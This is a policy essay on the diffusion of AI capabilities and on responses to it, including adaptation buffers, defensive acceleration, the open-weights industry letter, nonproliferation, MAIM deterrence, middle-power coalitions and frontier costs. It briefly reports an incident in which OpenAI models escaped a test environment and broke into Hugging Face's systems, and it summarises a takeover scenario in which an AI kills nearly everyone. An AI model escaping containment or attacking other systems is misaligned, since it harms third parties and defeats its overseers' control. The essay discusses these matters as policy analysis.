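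Selling the model would also be difficult. Governments can buy AI for ministries and armies, but most customers are businesses and consumers, who can choose a better American product. Leicht proposes treating the model like a warplane, which governments buy for security without expecting a financial return.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that many countries can share equipment that none would pay for alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with frontier-scale compute. The *Blueprint* takes CERN's system of proportional contributions as a model, and suggests that members could contribute money, computing, data or staff. But CERN publishes its results, while frontier developers protect their methods as trade secrets. An AI coalition would have to share such secrets among its members and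 keep them from its rivals. It could also fall behind the AI frontier while its members negotiate a budget, a problem CERN doesn't have because the laws of physics don't change.

The *Blueprint* concedes in a note that all these precedents would need significant changes to work at the necessary speed. At the end of November, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Leicht thinks a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a coalition that began construction today would probably miss that deadline before training anything on its own machines. It could start sooner by renting compute, as the *Blueprint* allows, but much of the compute for rent belongs to the American companies whose control the coalition wants to escape.

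## The view that capability spreads within months and society must adapt

If open-weight models keep following the leaders as closely as they do now, anyone will be able to download a model better than today's best closed one before a coalition of middle powers could finish its first data centre. People who hold this view want governments to worry less about who is first and more about the capabilities everyone will soon have. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. It argues that controlling who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

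### Why leaders meet a danger first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the spread with a simple model in which money buys computing operations and those operations produce performance. Cheaper chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation, so the same money buys more performance every year. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

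As AI development becomes more efficient, a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Suppose that a dangerous capability, such as finding serious flaws in operating systems, requires a certain level of performance. After one round of improvements, only the biggest spender can reach it. A mid-sized company reaches it after the next round, and eventually an individual does. By then the biggest spender is far past that level and may have discovered another dangerous capability. The biggest spenders therefore usually encounter a new danger first, although they may not notice it unless they test for it.

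Chip performance per dollar has doubled about every two years. Together with the eight-month halving from better algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability about fourfold each year. A model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later and about $100,000 after five years. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a similar CNAS estimate of a thousandfold fall in five years.

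It takes years for a capability to come within reach of small groups that must pay for their own training. It spreads within months only when a company with a large budget publishes its model's weights, because nobody else then has to pay for the training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that two Chinese open models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. Spread within months therefore depends on a handful of mostly Chinese companies continuing to publish. If they stopped, capabilities would still spread, but more slowly.

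Either way, the leaders wouldn't necessarily lose their advantage. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up fully only where extra performance stops being useful. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model would add little. In financial trading, by contrast, a slightly better model can take most of the profit. Leading developers also widen their lead by raising their budgets and keeping their best methods secret. A government could accept all of this and still have to bargain for access to frontier models, as holders of the first view advise.

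### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. Governments can track who is building the most advanced AI by watching the few largest computing clusters, and she thinks chip export controls may help there. To stop terrorists from getting help with a smallpox weapon, however, governments would have to restrict a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year.

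Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects that trying to keep dangerous AI from people indefinitely would become similarly invasive and work less and less well.

Toner instead proposes using the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide release, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. During this period, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do. Against cyberattacks, they could train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the best models into defensive software and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile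 protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and fund vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses. Toner isn't a specialist in either field and offers these examples to show the scale of work required.

Much of this work falls to organisations that have never trained a model, including local governments, hospitals and software companies, and they need information from those that have. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments fund defensive tools that companies wouldn't build on their own and require leading developers to report dangerous capabilities. Early access to new models also helps defenders prepare, but it has gone mainly to powerful organisations. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that Anthropic's Glasswing programme gave early access to its Mythos model to defenders such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. A small state without such access would have to prepare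 for attacks using a model it couldn't test.

Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread a little or by seeing the danger sooner. To delay the spread, Toner supports the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biological work are one way to see the danger sooner. In 2025, she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to give such help.

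In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason for optimism about cyber defence. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once knocked major shopping sites offline. They also doubt that the US government is currently good at the patient funding and coordination that resilience requires.

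That doubt matters because the buffer is short. A software company can fix a flaw in a few months, but the hospitals and small agencies that use its product may take far longer to install the fix. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that frontier models may already be finding weaknesses faster than organisations can repair them, and cite analysts who think attackers may hold the advantage until defenders deploy AI on a similar scale. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would eliminate the buffer.

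Toner accepts that too short a buffer could lead to catastrophic attacks, and she is pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years. Slower progress at the frontier would space those threats out. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Such tools don't exist yet, so for now defenders have to work at the pace leading developers set.

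### Defensive acceleration

Toner treats the spread of dangerous AI as something to prepare for, while Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks some spread is itself a protection. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, advocates "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants inventors to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to choose ones that don't give a central authority more power. He links the two aims by arguing that free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest side rules, or to accept a protector who never gives up power.

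In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he applies the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. If the second-best AI were close behind, its owners could use it to protect buildings and computers. He argues that defence is hopeless mainly in worlds where one actor gets far ahead.

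Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The figures are rough guesses and depend on people installing the equipment almost everywhere. In computing, he expects developers with good bug-finding AI to remove serious flaws before they release their code, though he admits that he is more optimistic about cybersecurity than most experts.

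Toner wants the gap between the leaders and everyone else to be long enough for defenders to prepare, while Buterin wants it short enough that nobody can dominate. They also have different dangers in mind, because Toner's argument concerns human attackers and explicitly leaves out AI that escapes human control. A gap of some months might serve both purposes, but neither says how long it should be.

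Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that superintelligence may arrive before the world has built its defences. He proposes two stopgaps. The first is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. The second is a way to shut down 90 to 99 per cent of the world's computing power for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued use every week. This measure is highly centralised, although Buterin advocates decentralisation. He expects it to provide only limited extra time, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

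### The July 2026 letter

Many technology companies also argue that wide access makes people safer. On 24 July 2026, they published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on Microsoft's website. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Kimi K3 had just come out, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open models.

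The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace.

An incident that same month offers some support. OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But Hugging Face employs AI engineers, and most victims don't. The safety organisation SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology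 tasks it set, so an attacker could get as much help from the model as a defender. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Many signatories would also profit from open models. The State of AI notes that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft hosts both open and closed ones. The letter also defends distillation, which helps smaller developers. Self-interest doesn't explain every signature, since Mozilla and the Linux Foundation are nonprofits. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, and Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading companies' support was genuine. They gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

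Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. Critics accused it of protecting its closed-model business. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, its CEO, Dario Amodei, denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and called for mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that risk assessments determine how openly a developer may release a model. Tests could show whether a particular model helps attackers more than defenders. The letter's signatories largely assume that it won't.

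### Harms that favour the attacker

Preparation is useful only if a defence exists. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. A few extra months also wouldn't be enough if a defence takes years to develop. Amodei worries that AI could quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even at the speed of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed COVID-19 vaccines.

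Some biological dangers may appear first in specialised tools rather than in frontier models. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small laboratory could therefore develop a dangerous specialised tool before any leading company had warned of the danger.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker who knows how to make a weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene at each stage by screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous substances and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI. But they would help much less if Amodei is right that ordinary materials will be enough, or if AI becomes good at teaching laboratory skills.

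Toner and Buterin both favour defences that work without knowing which virus is coming, such as protective equipment and air filters. These don't require waiting for a vaccine, but fitting out a country's buildings would take years, so the work has to begin well before frontier AI has the capability. Buterin adds that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an attack. That might restrain a government or a powerful AI with a lot to lose, but it is less likely to stop a group that would be satisfied with killing thousands.

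Holders of this view expect restrictions on AI to delay the danger but not prevent it, even for a harm that no defence can stop, because costs keep falling. Pilz and colleagues still think the delay could be worthwhile. They want governments to watch for capabilities that heavily favour attackers and to prepare ways of restricting them before they spread.

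## The view that the spread must be prevented

People who hold the fourth view think advanced AI could put weapons that kill a million people per attack within many people's reach, so governments should keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading. A defence that stops nine attacks in ten is good protection against ransomware but may be too weak against such weapons. Most people who hold this view would limit the spread by controlling chips, model weights and access to models. Some would stop everyone, including the leading companies, from building superintelligence.

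### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy.

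Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Scientists couldn't keep the method secret for long, because others would rediscover it, and no government could confiscate all the glass and batteries. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

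According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely at some level of technology unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't watch people closely enough to reliably prevent acts that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one person in a million. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

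### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose *n* people hold a weapon, and each independently has a probability *p* of carrying out a successful attack in a given period. The chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows.

| Number of holders | *p* = 1 in 100 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 | *p* = 1 in a million |
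|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Defences reduce *p*, because *p* counts only successful attacks. With a million holders and a one-in-a-million chance each, defences that stop nine attacks in ten would cut the risk from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. A tenfold increase in holders would cancel that gain. A longer period also raises the risk, just as extra holders do. Ten holders who each have a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking in any one year reach a combined risk of 39 per cent over fifty years, so even a small group isn't safe indefinitely.

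The number of holders can also be hard to determine. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the United States delegated launch authority several levels down its chain of command for much of the Cold War. Similarly, an AI company counts as more than one holder if many of its employees could copy its model weights.

Holders rarely make decisions independently in practice, and some connections between them lower the risk. If 1,000 people belong to 100 groups whose members only act together, and each group has a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking, the risk of an attack is about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if each person independently had that chance. A shared obstacle can also limit the risk. If a weapon design has a 50 per cent chance of not working for anyone, the risk of a successful attack can't exceed 50 per cent, however many people have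 the design.

Bostrom expects a first attack to inspire copycats. They wouldn't change the chance of at least one attack, but they would increase the number of attacks and so the total harm, which matters if it takes hundreds of ruined cities to bring down a civilisation.

Well-meaning people can also cause a disaster by mistake. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors share a goal but judge the evidence differently, and the one who most underestimates the danger decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten companies could each publish a dangerous model's weights, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the model safe. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 65 per cent. They could greatly reduce that chance by agreeing to publish only if most of them judge the model safe.

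Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to cause destruction, would cut the risk from destructive technologies by only 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of attackers changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

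Bostrom thinks a general solution would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such surveillance could make tyranny permanent, and doesn't say whether the protection would be worth the risk. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines. Companies that sell access to closed AI models already work in a similar way, whereas publishing a model's weights is like selling the machine.

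### Keeping AI from rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turn these worries into a programme for governments in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to influence the intentions of superpowers but limit the capabilities of rogue actors such as terrorists. A superpower can probably build advanced AI whatever others want, but threats may restrain it because it has cities and an economy to lose. Threats won't restrain a terrorist who is willing to die, so governments have to keep the means out of reach.

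The strategy's approach to rogue actors is called nonproliferation and has three parts. For compute security, governments would treat advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium, by licensing sales, tracking the chips and checking that buyers still have them. Information security means protecting model weights and research secrets from theft. AI security covers models already in use. Developers would train them to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users ask, and verify the identity of customers, such as biologists, who have a legitimate need for sensitive help.

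These measures depend on one another, because safeguards on a commercial model don't stop someone who has its weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore regard publishing the weights of a dangerous model as irreversible proliferation. American law alone couldn't prevent such releases, because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models.

But China has its own reasons to fear terrorists with biological weapons. Michael Mazarr works at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he suggests that Washington and Beijing coordinate on this danger, although he rejects much of the rest of the strategy.

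### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence between superpowers. A state about to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it might either use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government expects sabotage, none should try to win the race outright.

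Under the strategy, responses would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and possibly wider hostilities. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. States would discuss their red lines in advance, allow inspections and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

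RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr were among the first critics, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr has since restated their case. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so isn't credible. They also argue that each government would study the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

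The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence, doubts that sabotage would achieve enough. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A government that expects to gain permanent dominance may accept the delays that sabotage causes.

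MIRI also questions whether there would be a clear point at which to attack. AI is taking over AI research gradually, so a government could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Its rival would need inspections to know when to attack, but is supposed to obtain them by threatening to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that spies can count data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. American officials said they were surprised by R1, the model that China's DeepSeek released in January 2025. A similar surprise could leave a rival no time to respond, while a large order of chips for an ordinary cloud service could cause a false alarm.

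In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They expect governments to spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so clear warnings and inspections would reduce the danger. They cite projections in which recursive self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet no rival has shut the grid down.

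The first part of this reply is convincing, since a frightened government won't wait for a doctrine before it acts. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while automated research would happen out of sight in a data centre.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their societies better able to withstand AI-related harm. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one side total control. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. But when a data centre can survive an attack, nobody can stop it if its AI becomes dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller's approach is therefore safer if progress is gradual, as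 Mazarr expects, than if AI that improves itself produces a sudden leap.

Both approaches also concern states other than the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A coalition of middle powers that came close to the frontier could also face threats to its own data centres.

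### A halt led by middle powers

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other governments can observe both, but stopping development at that point would also delay some of AI's benefits. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), aims to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. It would monitor training runs above one size and ban those above a higher threshold. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would also restrict some research, because better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the computation needed.

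The draft is written as a deal between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July call by Kokotajlo and Larsen, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, for a deal among all major powers. They want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Both plans require the superpowers to agree from the start.

Another proposal would begin with countries that can't win the race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the scenario study that expects the leader to pull further ahead once AI does most AI research, argues that most middle powers would do better to prevent anyone from building superintelligence than to rely on a superpower ally. It describes relying on an ally as a bet that the ally will keep its AI under control and still respect the smaller country's sovereignty after winning.

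Their agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing their AI services. If a non-member pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. As more countries joined, the rest would lose more by staying out, and eventually one superpower might join to avoid being the last one isolated.

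This coalition wouldn't need a frontier laboratory or the $500 billion that Leicht thinks a rival model would cost. Europe's chipmaking machines would give it leverage without any new construction. But Washington could break it up the same way it could break up Leicht's. The researchers accept this objection and suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave. Those penalties might also discourage countries from joining.

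Timing is an even harder problem. The researchers concede that a superpower might accept complete economic isolation for a while if it believes total victory is close. Sanctions are therefore most likely to work while superintelligence still seems distant, but that is when governments have the least reason to give up American AI services and risk a trade war. The plan depends on middle powers becoming convinced of the danger before a superpower believes it is close to winning.

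Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a voluntary moratorium because rivals couldn't trust one another to obey it. The middle-power plan and MIRI's draft both include verification, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about what to prohibit and how soon. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is likely to be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

### The comparison with fissile material

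Much of this thinking borrows from nuclear arms control, which has worked better than many other attempts to contain a technology. More than eighty years after the first atomic bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state actor has ever had one. Lawfare argues, however, that even before the digital era, weapons spread quickly to countries with the means to build them, and that AI will spread faster because digital technology is easy to copy.

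Nuclear weapons spread slowly because few countries could produce fissile material. Soviet spies obtained American bomb secrets, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own fissile material, and Bostrom cites a historian's judgement that without the secrets it would have needed only another year or two to build a bomb. By contrast, someone who steals a frontier model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

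| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Who can make more? | States with enrichment plants or suitable reactors | A few companies, above all TSMC | Anyone with a copy |
| Does the amount needed fall over time? | Very little | Yes, every year | One copy is always enough |
| Can inspectors account for it? | Largely | Partly, since millions are already in use | No, once copies are public |

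The comparison therefore works much better for chips than for weights. Chips come from a short supply chain, and large clusters are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centres are so big and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. An article in the online magazine Persuasion makes a similar argument for a moratorium, but warns that within years superintelligence could require so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

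This could happen quickly if, as estimated earlier, better algorithms halve the necessary computation every eight months. To catch anyone training a model that needs a cluster of 100,000 chips today, inspectors would have to detect clusters of about 4,400 of the same chips in three years and about 550 in five, assuming the training takes the same time. Restricting research, as MIRI proposes, might slow this decline, but it would require governments to police ideas as well as hardware.

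The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for accepting inspections and giving up the bomb. Governments that agreed not to build frontier AI would probably want guaranteed access to someone else's, but a supplier that can switch off a model within days would find it hard to make that guarantee credible.

Even if a model's weights leak, chip controls limit how much the people who obtain them can do. A group with 64 chips could run a model like Kimi K3, but not the thousands of copies needed to automate a research programme or a large part of an economy. Chip controls therefore work best against states and companies that need AI on a large scale. They can also prevent a terrorist group from training its own frontier model, but they can't stop it from asking a downloaded model for help with a single weapon. To prevent that, governments would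 have to keep the weights of dangerous models from being published or stolen.

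## Can money buy a place at the frontier?

Building a frontier model, rather than downloading or stealing one, costs much more than the training run itself. Outsiders used to guess at the full cost, but this autumn Anthropic showed its accounts to investors before selling shares to the public.

### What a frontier programme costs

The largest training run of publicly known size produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for estimating the cost of a run from the number of calculations. A run of that size costs about $1.1 billion if the developer rents older Nvidia chips at $2 an hour and runs them at a quarter of their theoretical speed. Owning the chips is cheaper. Poleg, in *The price of the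 frontier*, puts the costliest known run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Newer models may have cost more, but their developers keep the figures private.

AI companies spend most of their research money on things other than the final training runs for the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to those final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Final runs took 12 per cent of the research computing budget at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that spent far less.

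The cost has since grown a great deal. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that in the first half of 2026 about two-thirds of this spending went on training, research and the company's own use of its models, rather than on serving customers. If that share still holds, Anthropic is now spending at a rate of about $26 billion a year on computing to develop AI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026.

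Someone must first build the data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Its other estimates range from about $30 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt, depending on whether the gigawatt covers the whole site or only the servers.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a large AI data centre. Epoch AI's cost model assumes an American price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and servers that draw 71 per cent of their maximum power on average. On those assumptions, a one-gigawatt site uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year, while its total annual cost is $8.5 billion, with construction and chips spread over their working lives. Free electricity would save only about 7 per cent. The lifespan of the chips matters far more, since replacing them every three years would raise the annual cost to about $13 billion.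 A Gulf state with cheap energy gains little from the low price, though it may gain a lot from being able to connect a large site quickly.

Staff are the other big expense. In its 2024 study of older models, Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 per cent of development costs to research staff. Anthropic's accounts suggest the share can't be much higher now. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that computing and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, which left $5.3 billion for salaries, sales and all other expenses.

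### Following is cheaper than matching, but not cheap

The same 2024 study found that the cost of a final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. Spending may now be growing faster. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, although these figures cover all computing and not just final runs.

Meanwhile, old capabilities get cheaper. If better algorithms keep halving the necessary computation every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. But if the leader's training bill triples each year, its newest model will cost $3 billion in a year and $9 billion in two. A developer that waits two years will then need 72 times as much money to match the leader as to reproduce today's model.

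We can work out from this what it costs to stay a fixed number of years behind the leader. If the leader's bill grows by a factor of *g* each year and efficiency improves by a factor of *e*, which is 2.8 for an eight-month halving, a follower *L* years behind pays 1/(*g* × *e*)ᴸ of what the leader pays at the same moment.

| Distance behind the leader | Share of the leader's bill if that bill triples each year | Share if it quadruples |
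|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 34% | 30% |
| 1 year | 12% | 9% |
| 2 years | 1.4% | 0.8% |

If Anthropic spends $26 billion a year on development, as it seems to, these shares come to about $8 billion or $9 billion a year for a follower six months behind, $2 billion or $3 billion for one a year behind, and $200 million to $400 million for one two years behind. Because the shares stay constant, the follower's bill triples or quadruples each year along with the leader's. A government that budgets $3 billion this year needs at least $9 billion next year to avoid falling further behind.

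Companies following the frontier seem to lag less than the table suggests. In the periods that Denain and Wu studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai $216 million, or 3 to 4 per cent of OpenAI's 2024 figure. By the table's estimate, that should have left them about a year and a half behind, yet open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by only about four months on average. The comparison is loose, because the best open models often come from other companies, but the difference is large enough to need explaining.

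Efficiency may be improving faster than the eight-month halving time implies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that estimate with two others, of six and seven and a half months, so it isn't an outlier. But Epoch AI now thinks the training computation needed for a fixed capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher estimate by tracking the least computation any model has needed to reach each level of capability. If the leader's training bill triples each year, a follower one year behind would pay about 3 per cent of the leader's current bill with a tenfold gain, and about half of one per cent with a sixtyfold gain. The sixtyfold estimate depends on subjective weights, so it is better treated as an upper bound.

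Followers may also save money by learning from the leaders. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. A follower can also skip many experiments once it knows which ideas worked. A company that experiments less should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs, so Denain and Wu compared how the companies divided their budgets. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and with only three companies to compare, they call the evidence inconclusive.

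If following the leaders is cheap because algorithms improve quickly, a late entrant can keep doing it no matter what the leaders do. If it is cheap because followers have access to the leaders' models, the cost could jump when the leaders restrict that access.

The price of using AI is falling quickly too. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 13 each year since 2023, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a yearly factor of five to ten. This helps a country that wants to run AI much more than one that wants to train the best model.

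### Who could pay

Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, more than half of what France spends on its armed forces. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, holds about $2 trillion and could pay one year's bill with 2 per cent of its assets. The growth in costs would be harder to afford than the first year's bill. A programme that cost $40 billion in its first year, with costs tripling annually, would use up Leicht's $500 billion within three years and cost about $1.6 trillion over four.

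No one can sustain such growth for long. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put this year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, and if that tripled a few more times, it would exceed what the world economy could supply. A slowdown would help wealthy latecomers, because a rich state could then reach the leaders' level of spending and stay there.

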